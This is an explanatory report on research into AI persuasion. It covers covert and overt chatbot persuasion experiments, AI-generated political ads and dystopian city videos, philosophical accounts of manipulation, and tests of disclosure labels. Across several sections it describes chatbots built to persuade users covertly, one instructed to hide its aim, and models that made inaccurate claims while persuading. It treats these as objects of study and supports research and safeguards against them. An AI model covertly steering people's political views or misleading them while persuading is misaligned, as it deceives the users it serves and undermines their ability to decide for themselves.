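The experiments with letters from 2050 and with the As-If Machine don't show whether the effects last or appear outside experiments. Powdthavee et al. and Ashkinaze et al. paid people to take part online and asked for their views on the policy only once, immediately after the message. The gain of 0.54 SD in support for satellite security was therefore measured within minutes, among people with a financial reason to finish the task. Experiments on other kinds of AI persuasion suggest that a third of the initial effect, or slightly more, remains after several weeks. The effects appear far smaller in everyday settings, mainly because few people give political messages much attention.

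### How long the effects last

Elections are a hard test of persuasion because many voters have firm views on the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They ran the experiment before Americans chose a president in 2024, and again in 2025 before Canada's federal election and Poland's presidential one.

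In the American experiment, voters explained their preference in writing, and the chatbot received the explanation before they talked for about six minutes. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris after talking with a pro-Harris chatbot, while Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking with a pro-Trump one. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

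AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the shift among Trump supporters was about four times the average effect of television advertisements researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. But the shift is measured in points on a preference scale, not in votes. Someone who moves from 5 to 9 out of 100 in favour of Harris will still vote for Trump.

When Lin and colleagues contacted participants again some weeks later, about a third of the initial shift remained, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. A shift of 3.9 points would therefore have shrunk to about 1.3. In the policy conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The two results are close, even though one concerns candidates and the other policies. The persistence of these effects makes it less likely that participants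 were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because that motive should be weaker in a separate survey weeks later.

Both results come from conversations that relied more on facts than on stories. Lin and colleagues found that their models persuaded people with relevant evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. Some of the evidence was wrong, and models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Some of what people still believed weeks later may therefore have been based on false claims.

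If the effects of co-written stories faded at the same rate, the satellite effect of 0.54 SD would be about 0.18 SD after a few weeks, and the science-funding effect would be too small to detect in a study of that size. But the effects of stories may not fade in the same way. Psychologists call influence that grows with time a "sleeper effect", and it usually happens because people remember what a message said but forget why they doubted it. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) found this pattern in fiction, where claims placed inside a story influenced readers' beliefs more after two weeks than straight away.

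Readers also have an obvious reason to doubt a letter from 2050. A parent might forget Pat's letter but keep the impression that warming will exceed the worst projections. But Appel and Richter measured belief in factual claims, and a reader can come to believe a claim about the climate without changing their position on a carbon tax. Their result justifies a follow-up, but it doesn't show that the letters had a delayed effect on policy support. The follow-up would be fairly cheap, because online panels let researchers invite the same people back.

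### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Participants in all of these experiments had a persuasive conversation because the researchers gave them one. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when persuasion has to fit into ordinary use of a chatbot. The preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

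- **Covert persuasion:** for eight weeks, a custom-built chatbot argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- **No persuasion:** the person used an unmodified chatbot.
- **Overt persuasion:** the person used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the single overt conversation. On a question with two possible answers, the covert persuasion shifted responses by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation shifted them by 21.

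The covert effect may be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.09 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that margin. Even without that adjustment, the upper limit for the covert effect would be about 0.12 SD, a third of the overt effect.

Kalla argues that chatbots cannot force users into overt persuasion, so survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. This argument is partly persuasive. People use chatbots for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet or planning a meal, and many may seldom mention economic policy. When they do, a chatbot that must persuade covertly can't list 20 facts in a row, the approach that worked best in the conversations described earlier.

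The timing of the conversations also affects how far the result extends. The overt conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade than that of a covert argument from the first week. Outside the experiment, a company that wanted to influence its users could have its chatbot raise the topic itself, which would create more chances to persuade but also more chances for users to notice. Covert persuasion also raises the question of what users, or participants in an experiment, have agreed to.

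A letter from 2050 is closer to the overt condition, since the reader can see its position. It also has the same weakness as the overt conversation, because somebody has to choose to start it.

### Exposure

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, an idea they take from the political scientist John Zaller. A person has to receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the second step, because they pay people to complete the first. The effect on everyone a campaign targets depends on both:

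average change among everyone targeted = share who attend × average change among those who attend

Suppose a campaign's chatbot raises support for a transport bill by 10 points out of 100 among voters who talk to it. If 40% of the campaign's target voters talked to it, average support among all of them would rise by 4 points. If only 1.7% did, the average would rise by 0.17 points. A video that raised support by 1 point among its viewers would raise the average by 0.4 points if 40% of the target voters watched it, more than twice the chatbot's effect at 1.7% participation.

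In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text with voters. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of an hour or more. However, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns as using the texts to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

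The calculation assumes that people who reply react as experimental participants do, which may be wrong. Voters who answer a campaign's text are probably more interested in politics than those who don't, and some will already agree with the campaign. Attention is also a problem in experiments. Although the parents in the letters experiment were paid, about a third of those who passed the quality checks opened only one of the two texts.

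### Whether experiments overstate the risk

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views strongly, and trust the AI as a source by default. A canvasser at the door has none of these advantages. Simon (2026) makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describing persuasiveness as the easy part, getting someone's attention as difficult, and shifting a view the person already holds as harder still.

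Tadepalli goes further and concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world, citing the midterms as part of the evidence. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements and lost badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign.

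This makes a very large effect unlikely, but doesn't show whether there was a small effect or none. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and polls miss for many reasons. Small average effects are hard to detect even in a randomised experiment. Suppose a message raises support by 0.2 SD among its readers. If everyone in the message group reads it, researchers need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only 5% read it, the average effect falls to 0.01 SD, and they need about 157,000 in each group. An election has no comparison group, so its result could not reveal an effect that small.

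Tadepalli's other main example is foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In its first report on them, in 2024, OpenAI covered five operations and rated none above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Some operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations failed to reach an audience, so they provide little evidence about how persuasive their posts would have been. The models they used were also much weaker than those of 2026.

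One of several counterarguments is that chatbots have only a moderate cost advantage. Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods, once the expense of reaching people is included. A million dollars would then persuade 10,000 voters by traditional methods and roughly 13,000 to 21,000 with chatbots. A campaign can use this advantage only if it finds enough people who are willing to talk to a chatbot.

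Social media feeds weaken the objection about attention, at least for short messages. A conversation with a chatbot requires the user to reply, but a feed can start playing a video to someone who was looking for football results. Tadepalli's argument concerns direct communication and explicitly excludes an AI that controls what a platform recommends.

Small effects can also matter a great deal in a close race, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments that puts the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice. If 1,700 of 100,000 voters replied to a chatbot and one in 20 of them switched candidates, those 85 switches would change the margin by 170 votes. Most elections aren't that close, but some are. Fading matters less in elections, because a campaign can send its messages in the last few days before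 the vote. But that timing doesn't help a policy that needs public support for decades, such as a carbon tax.

Experiments have also found effects on people's actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a persuasive conversation with AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than an AI conversation on a neutral topic did. The eight petitions dealt with subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. The written statements about AI's effect on jobs did not produce a similar increase in petition signing. Because the participants had agreed to have the conversation, the experiment strengthens the evidence that AI can persuade people who receive its messages, but it does not address the problem of reaching them.

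The experiments therefore seem to give a reasonable estimate of how messages affect people who pay attention, but a poor estimate of how they affect a whole population. A field test of a future-scenario message would have to measure both effects. Researchers could send a letter written as if from 2050 to a random half of the households on a list, then survey all the households a month later without mentioning the letter.

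### Depicted futures in real campaigns

Campaigners have been using AI to depict the future since at least 2023. That April, when Joe Biden announced his re-election campaign, the Republican National Committee released a video about what a second Biden term might bring. AI-generated images showed China attacking Taiwan, closed banks, crowds at the southern border and a locked-down San Francisco. The committee disclosed the use of AI in small on-screen text.

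The video has most of the parts of a future-scenario message, including a choice (an election rather than a single policy) and vivid consequences. But it doesn't explain how re-electing Biden would lead to an invasion of Taiwan, so viewers have to infer the connection.

Three months later, the Polish politician Dariusz Matecki used the same structure in a video predicting disaster if the centrist Donald Tusk came to power, according to EDMO's *How the European far-right is using AI-generated content to engage voters*. Its AI-generated images showed caricatured transgender teachers in schools and illegal immigrants breaking into the country. Tusk came to power anyway, but that is little evidence of what effect the video had, just as the Republican defeat is little evidence of what effect the midterm advertisements had.

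By 2025 the usual format was a city or country and a future year. In April, Silvia Sardone, an Italian member of the European Parliament, shared "Milan in 2050", in which squares have become chaotic markets and churches have become mosques, and asked whether people really wanted this future. In June the British far-right activist Tommy Robinson reposted "London in 2050", which shows Big Ben smouldering above piles of rubbish and crowds in Islamic dress. For the Dutch election that October, Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom (PVV) released an AI video of women in headscarves titled "Netherlands in 2050". Wilders has predicted that Islam will be the country's largest religion by then. According to Malpas in *AI tools ‘exploited’ for racist European city videos*, about 6% of the Dutch population identifies as Muslim.

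Some people who share these clips suggest that AI is objectively predicting the future. Reporters at the news agency AFP tested this by asking ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and the video generator Veo 3 to show London and other cities in 2050. The depictions were generally positive. The bleakness comes from the person writing the prompt, and producing it takes little skill. Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation, found that ChatGPT would not depict ethnic groups in degrading ways, but would draw "a bleak, diverse, survivalist London" and then add mosques.

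Robinson's post received more than half a million views, which is a rough measure of how widely the video spread. The figure doesn't show how many people watched to the end, and people who follow a far-right activist are likely to oppose immigration already. One viewer replied that "Europe in general is doomed", but the reply doesn't show whether the viewer already held that opinion before watching.

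### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The most systematic count of AI in a political campaign comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising in the United States. Its researchers looked for advertisements with an AI label, followed news reports, and checked for AI visuals and deepfakes. Their running totals grew quickly:

| Count as of | AI-made advertisements | Spending |
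|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| Late October | – | At least $187 million |

The first total comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). Campaigns for Congress and for governor had spent almost $2 billion on advertising by then, and the AI-made advertisements the researchers had found were equal to about 1% of that. The October figures come from Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026) and from Tadepalli. All these figures are probably too low, since advertisers can use AI without anyone noticing. Some of the growth may reflect better detection and the usual rise in spending as an election approaches.

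In early September, 69% of these advertisements had no disclaimer about AI, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). No federal law requires one. The unlabeled advertisements accounted for 78% of the spending, averaging roughly $550,000 each compared with $350,000 for labeled ones. The true share without a label is probably higher than 69%, because the researchers find AI-made advertisements partly by searching for disclaimers.

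None of these figures measures persuasion. In September, *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the advertisements would bring out voters. More than a month later, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) still described their electoral impact as yet to be seen. A campaign may use AI to make much the same advertisement without paying for actors and a film crew, so the use of AI alone doesn't make an advertisement more persuasive.

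The totals also include messages that aren't about the future. Political Wire's examples include defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card, which attack opponents rather than show life under a policy. Nearly all of the campaign material described here, including the videos of European cities, is images or video, so the closest experimental evidence on the videos comes from research on AI-generated pictures of car-free streets and climate disasters, which had mixed results. Language models have a clearer role in the text-message campaigns, but those are conversations with voters, not stories about 2050.

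## When is a message about the future manipulative?

A message about the future is manipulative if it persuades people by distorting what a policy would do, or by hiding how the sender is trying to influence them. Fear and vivid detail alone don't make it manipulative. This view is disputable because philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation, and the same message can count as manipulative under one leading account but not under another.

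*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes the "Daisy" television ad from the 1964 US presidential election, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. A voiceover insinuates that the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Like the recent videos of European cities in 2050, the ad depicts a disaster that might follow a political choice. People often treat it as a standard example of political manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to identify anything deceptive in its appeal to fear.

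### What counts as manipulation

One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Suppose a campaign infers from a voter's posts that she is anxious and sends her an especially frightening letter written as if from 2050. Although she can see that the letter is frightening, she doesn't know that the campaign chose it because she is anxious.

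*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) raises an objection to this account. People commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, even though these are hard to miss. A defender can reply that someone who notices a guilt trip can weigh it like any other pressure, so if they give in, they have yielded to a bad reason rather than been manipulated. That reply protects the definition, but it means the Daisy ad isn't manipulative either, as long as viewers knew what it was meant to do.

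The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996, based on the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. Ideally, beliefs are true, desires are for things a person has reason to want, and emotions suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone away from those ideals, openly or not. On this account, the Daisy ad was manipulative if its makers were trying to create more fear of Goldwater than the evidence justified.

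Two later accounts deal with AI. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) focus mainly on systems that learn to manipulate people without their designers wanting it. They discuss four features: whether training rewards the system for influencing people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The paper doesn't settle on a definition.

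*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to persuade people by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to undermine their decision-making. The paper contrasts this with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

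| Account | Intent | Concealment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Required | Required | Mainly a loss of control over one's own decisions |
| Faulty mental states | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Carroll and colleagues | Problems with requiring it and with leaving it out | Probably required | Disputed, because some manipulation may benefit people |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Not part of the definition | Not required | Likely damage to the decision process, even if the outcome is good |

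The disagreement about intent matters when a language model's output contains an accidental exaggeration. Suppose nobody on the research team intended the exaggerated claim about temperatures in Pat's bad letter. If manipulation requires intent, the claim is only a mistake, but it could still be manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

Carroll and colleagues mention an intermediate position, which they attribute to Baron, that a manipulator need only be pursuing an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. This seems right for campaigns. A campaign that sends thousands of letters without checking them can't excuse any exaggerations in them by saying the model wrote them.

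On concealment, Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. The claim about coercion doesn't fit a letter, because a parent who resents a letter's appeal to guilt can put it down.

Researchers still often define AI manipulation by what it hides. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026) defines it as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading indicator of manipulation.

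El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm to a person's decision-making from harm caused by the outcome. An exaggerated letter that wins support for a good climate policy causes only the first kind. Harm to decision-making is the better test for policy messages. Persuading people to favour a carbon tax leads to a harmful outcome only if the tax is a bad idea, which is what the public is arguing about. Supporters and opponents of the tax could still agree that a letter misstates its effects.

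### The argument that stories get around reason

Some critics object to persuasive stories in general, including accurate ones. Their argument has three premises:

1. Stories reduce counterarguing, which means raising objections to a message in one's own mind.
2. Influence that reduces counterarguing gets around reason.
3. Influence that gets around reason is manipulative.

If all three are true, every future-scenario message that works as a story is manipulative.

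There is reasonable evidence that stories reduce counterarguing. For example, Green and Brock found that more immersed readers picked out fewer false notes. But stories don't remove all objections, as the complaints about implausible satellite stories show.

The inference from fewer objections to bypassed reasoning is weaker, because people also stop objecting when they learn something. Suppose someone opposes spending on satellite security because they think an attack on satellites would affect only television. A story in which card payments fail would remove that objection, and so would a factual leaflet on the same point. We can't tell from a count of objections whether a message informed its readers or distracted them.

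The meaning of "getting around reason" is also unclear. Taken strictly, it covers only messages that affect behaviour without any deliberation, as subliminal advertising is popularly imagined to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this standard is too strict to count exaggeration or guilt trips as manipulation. It would also exclude a letter that someone reads and thinks about.

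El-Sayed and colleagues also describe influence that counters reason by triggering emotions or desires that people are aware of but that contradict their considered judgement. A letter could do this to a parent who thinks a tax is too high but supports it after reading about Pat's ruined wedding. The letters experiment gives little sign that this happened, since support for the policy did not detectably change.

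The last premise fails because some influence that doesn't appeal to reason seems acceptable. Carroll and colleagues give the example of graphic warnings about smoking, which may give smokers no new information but aren't clearly manipulative. They also report that the researchers who proposed an earlier definition of manipulation, which includes bypassing rational deliberation, worried that it might wrongly include a harmless story that plays on emotions.

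Influence can also be manipulative when it engages a person's reason. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane tells the friend about recent crashes. The friend reasons from true statements, but those statements suggest that the flight is more dangerous than it is.

If a story makes readers less likely to look for mistakes, they will miss more of them. The sender then has a duty to do some of the checking that a sceptical reader would have done. The argument supports this narrower point, but it doesn't show that stories are manipulative in general.

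### Real dependencies and justified fear

A story can also correct a mistaken view by showing people what they depend on. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' satellite study, 34.7% of the substantive comments about what had worked described everyday dependence on satellites or a vulnerability the participant hadn't noticed. About a third of those comments concerned card and phone payments. One participant who had not expected to be affected wrote, "I realized that a lot of what I use works on these systems."

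Payments do depend partly on satellites, so participants like this one probably ended up better informed. But the comments are weak evidence of learning, because the people who wrote them were asked what had worked. A short quiz before and after the story would show whether participants had picked up true beliefs about satellites, false ones, or both.

Emotions can fit the facts too. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotional information into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making people feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral. By the same reasoning, a frightening story about a real and serious danger can make readers as concerned as they should be.

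Whether fear is justified depends on how likely the danger is and how bad it would be, but a scene usually conveys only how bad. Suppose an attack that stops card payments for several days has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. The chance that it happens at least once in ten years is about 1%. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10, the ten-year chance is about 65%. The same story could describe both situations and might cause the same fear, although the case for spending on prevention is much stronger in the second.

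### Honesty about a future nobody can check

Nobody can check today whether Pat's wedding will take place indoors. But the letter also claims that rejecting certain policies would lead to a future like this one. The grounds for that conditional claim exist now, and an honest sender can show them to readers.

The most basic requirement is a causal model of the steps from the policy to the outcome, with a source for that model. The Daisy ad had neither. For the story about medical care, the sender would need evidence that cutting training grants reduces the number of specialists, and an estimate of how much longer patients would then wait.

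The sender should also state the assumptions behind the message. In the good letter from 2050, "governments around the world finally came together" to adopt climate policies. The survey then asked American parents about a package that the US government would adopt and pay for partly through higher income tax. The benefits in the letter depend on other countries acting too, but a reader could easily conclude that the American package would produce all of them. One sentence about the role of other countries would prevent that.

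Likelihoods matter because most policies could lead to several outcomes. Suppose a model of the cut to training grants gives these results:

| Extra wait for a specialist | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% |
| 4 months | 30% |
| 12 months | 10% |

In the model, the delay has a 60% chance of being one month, a 30% chance of being four months and a 10% chance of being 12 months, so the average is 3 months. A story about a 12-month delay describes a possible outcome, but a reader who takes it as typical will overestimate the average delay fourfold. The sender could depict the one-month delay, show all three, or say that the story depicts the worst tenth of cases. Choosing the worst case without saying so misleads people even if every detail comes from the model.

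Every story has to show some outcome, but a sender can't use that to justify choosing one because it misleads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented, by pointing out that passengers on a crowded train will inevitably bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle someone to push a rival for a job out of the door.

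A letter could come with a short note that gives its source, its main assumptions and the chance of the outcome it depicts, so none of this has to go into the story itself. People might not read the note, though, and it might not change their response if they did.

### Stories that explain and stories that persuade

Researchers on the ethics of science communication, including Michael Dahlstrom and Shirley Ho, distinguish stories that help people understand an issue from stories that try to win their agreement. De Lint and colleagues use this distinction to discuss their own stories about nuclear power. They also separate the period when the public is making up its mind from the period when a government is carrying out a decision.

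They think the objection to persuasive stories is strongest in the first period, because democratic debate is supposed to depend on the better argument. But they think persuasion could still be justifiable then if the public can debate each case, for example when a story draws attention to a neglected view. Stories that aim at understanding are easier to defend, since they can include people in the discussion who would struggle with a technical debate.

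As a safeguard, De Lint and colleagues propose that a public institution that uses a story publish a report on how and why it made the story. They did this for their own stories by tracing the content to their survey of persuasive arguments. That record shows why an argument was likely to persuade people but not whether it was correct, so a record of the evidence for each claim would be more useful. De Lint and colleagues acknowledge that openness alone won't win over people who distrust public institutions.

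Asking readers whether a story feels manipulative isn't a reliable check either. Participants in the Dutch experiment rated whether "the person in the story comes across as manipulative". For one of the two stories, each additional point of agreement was associated with a contribution 7 to 9 percentage points lower. For the other, there was no clear link. The first result comes from only 49 people, and those who disliked nuclear power may have been quicker to see manipulation. Readers also wouldn't report the most successful hidden influence, because they wouldn't notice it.

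### Two letters from a stranger

The stranger's letters support a single policy package, though they look balanced because they show both a good and a bad 2050. They leave out a future in which the package is expensive and achieves little, and one in which the country rejects it but still benefits from cheap solar power. Adding those two futures would give readers a fairer basis for a decision.

The bad letter also dismisses an objection without answering it. It says that fossil fuel companies used "incredibly effective misinformation campaigns" to convince people that the tax increase would "destroy the economy", but it gives no evidence about the economic cost. The concern about reduced counterarguing is justified here, because the letter discourages a reasonable objection by discrediting the people who raise it as misinformed.

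In the letters' favour, their position is obvious, and they mention the higher taxes and the difficulty of the transition. They don't count as hidden influence, although Powdthavee and colleagues gave their study the neutral title "Perspectives on Future Scenarios" and explained it afterwards. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the exaggeration about temperatures and the treatment of the objection are both reasons for concern. The researchers could keep the format and fix both problems by rewriting a few sentences.

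### The same letters from the reader's child

Signing the letters as the reader's child doesn't deceive parents about who wrote them, because they typed in the child's details themselves and knew that no letter could arrive from 2050. A parent's concern for a child is also relevant to climate policy, since today's children will live with its results.

The signature is a problem because it adds emotional force without adding evidence. The real child hasn't endorsed a carbon tax, but the letter makes the child appear to plead for one. The bad letter includes the line "we didn't fight hard enough" and ends with "Missing you dad and the world we could have had". It encourages a father to feel responsible for a global outcome that his support could hardly affect. On the faulty-mental-states account, that is manipulative if the sender wants him to feel more guilt than he has reason to.

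The experiment gives little evidence that the appeal worked. Guilt averaged 2.39 out of 5 after the child's letters and 2.36 after the factual report. Parents who read the letters felt slightly less relaxed about climate change (1.83 compared with 1.98), but the difference was barely significant. An attempt at manipulation can be wrong even if it fails, so these results don't settle the ethical question.

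El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself, which can make a sound argument more relevant to someone. But they warn that it can make manipulative tactics more effective, for instance when a sender uses frightening messages on a person prone to anxiety. The source of the personal details also matters. A parent who types in a child's name knows why it appears in the letter. If a campaign bought the name from a data broker, the parent wouldn't know how the campaign had chosen its approach, and the letter would count as manipulative under the hidden-influence account.

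### An invented video of a ruined city

Videos such as "London in 2050" are the clearest case of manipulation among these four. They depict a ruined city without explaining how any policy would produce it, cite no source or estimate of likelihood, and show only an extreme outcome. They also match several tactics that El-Sayed and colleagues list, including fearmongering and portraying one group as alien.

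The political message of these videos is usually obvious, so a strict version of the hidden-influence account might not count them as manipulative. That seems a weakness of the account. The account does apply when people share such a video as AI's objective prediction, because this conceals that a person with a political aim chose what the video shows. A label saying that AI made the images wouldn't correct that impression, and could strengthen it.

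A bleak video of a city isn't always manipulative. An engineer could use a published flood model to show which streets a storm of a given size would flood, and state how likely that flooding is with and without a new barrier. Viewers might find the video just as frightening as a manipulative one, but they could check what it was based on.

### A story the reader helps to write

Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the As-If Machine could make real or invented risks feel personally relevant to a target audience. They think it is probably less risky than AI-generated content that people only read or watch, because participants write the story themselves and decide whether to accept each suggestion. They also told participants about the general scenario in advance. In earlier research they cite, an AI system shifted writers' attitudes through biased suggestions, and the writers did not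 know about the bias.

They acknowledge that these safeguards are limited. Anyone running the system could leave out the advance notice, and would control both the scenario and how strongly the AI steers the story. They conclude that active writing reduces the risk of manipulation but doesn't remove it.

Their own data give reason for caution about how much writing protects people. Participants who accepted less of the AI's text did not show detectably smaller changes in closeness or attitudes. Their sense of control over the story was unrelated to their attitudes, and people with unfavourable views of AI responded about as much as everyone else. These correlations don't prove that control is useless, but they are consistent with much of the influence coming from the scenario and from people's own elaboration of it. If so, rejecting the AI's suggestions would do little to reduce that influence.

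Participants knew the topic of their stories, but they also didn't see the plot that guided the AI's suggestions or the instruction to end without a rescue. Some noticed the steering anyway and complained that the AI kept returning to the scenario. The researchers changed the instructions before the satellite study to make the suggestions less repetitive. That probably improved the writing, but it may also have made the steering harder to notice.

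Whether a message is manipulative still depends heavily on the accuracy of its scenario. The medical story relies on a doubtful claim about waiting times, so it is closer to manipulation than the satellite story, which is based on real dependencies, even though the medical story had much less effect on attitudes.

For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people what kind of influence they want, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. This check could work here too. After measuring attitudes, researchers could show participants the hidden plot, the rule about the ending and the evidence for each causal claim, then ask about the policy again. If support fell, part of the original gain probably depended on something participants hadn't known.

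## What should people be told, and does telling them help?

Anyone who sends a message about the future should tell people who is trying to persuade them and how, what the scenario assumes, and whether AI wrote the message. In experiments, labeling a message as AI-generated barely changed how persuasive it was, while disclosing the intent to persuade cut its effect by about half. Researchers haven't yet tested how learning a scenario's assumptions affects readers. AI-specific laws focus on labeling.

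| What the disclosure reveals | Possible wording on a party's letter from 2050 |
|---|---|
| AI authorship | "A language model wrote this letter." |
| Sponsor | "The Green Future party paid for it." |
| Persuasive aim and method | "We want you to support a carbon tax, and we used your child's name to make the letter more moving." |
| Assumptions | "The letter assumes that other large economies adopt similar taxes. In our model, one run in ten turns out this well." |

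Identity disclosure means telling people that AI wrote a message, while intent disclosure means telling them that the message is meant to persuade them, on whose behalf, and by what method.

### An AI label compared with a statement of intent

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested both kinds of disclosure on 1,500 adults in the UK in late July 2026. Each person rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated the policy again. The chatbot followed the fact-based instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, which included hiding its aim.

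One group saw no disclosure, and its support for the policy rose by 12.6 points. A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card saying that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. Support in this group rose by 13.1 points. For the third group, the card added that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points.

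After adjustment for people's starting views, the label made a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 2.1. The intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). Everyone in the study talked to a persuasive chatbot, so the 12.6 points may include change that would have happened anyway, but this doesn't affect the comparisons between groups.

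The intent disclosure also made people view the campaign behind the chatbot less favourably, which the label alone did not do. People who saw the disclosure rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale than people who saw only the label. They also agreed more strongly, by 0.35 points, that such organisations are untrustworthy and should face public accountability.

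People may have been reacting partly to the secrecy rather than the persuasion. The card revealed that someone had told the chatbot to hide its purpose, and a campaign that never gave that instruction might lose less trust. The experiment can't separate these effects, because the aim, the method and the concealment always appeared together.

The result may also differ outside a survey. Participants had to complete two rounds of chat, but a voter who reads such a card can close the window. People who see the same notice every week may stop noticing it. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had swayed them after being warned that it would try.

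### Persuasion knowledge

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the result with persuasion knowledge, a concept from the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright. It refers to what people know about who tries to persuade them, why, and how. When people recognise an attempt, they can examine the message more critically or discount it. On this account, a disclosure matters only if it reveals an intention to persuade that people hadn't already recognised.

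The participants' answers fit this explanation. The intent disclosure raised awareness of the persuasion attempt by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale and arguing back by 0.49 points, while anger hardly changed. In the chat, 15.5% of participants who saw the intent disclosure used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the label. But the survey questions about these reactions came after the attitude measure, so the answers can't establish that the reactions caused the smaller shift.

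Participants learned very little from the label. In the group that wasn't shown one, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because labels have also failed to make messages less persuasive when most readers who saw no label didn't know that AI was the author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Only 31% of that last group thought the author was AI.

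The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone believed the label. Learning that a machine wrote an argument seems to give people little reason to doubt it, and less reason than learning that the author wants to change their minds.

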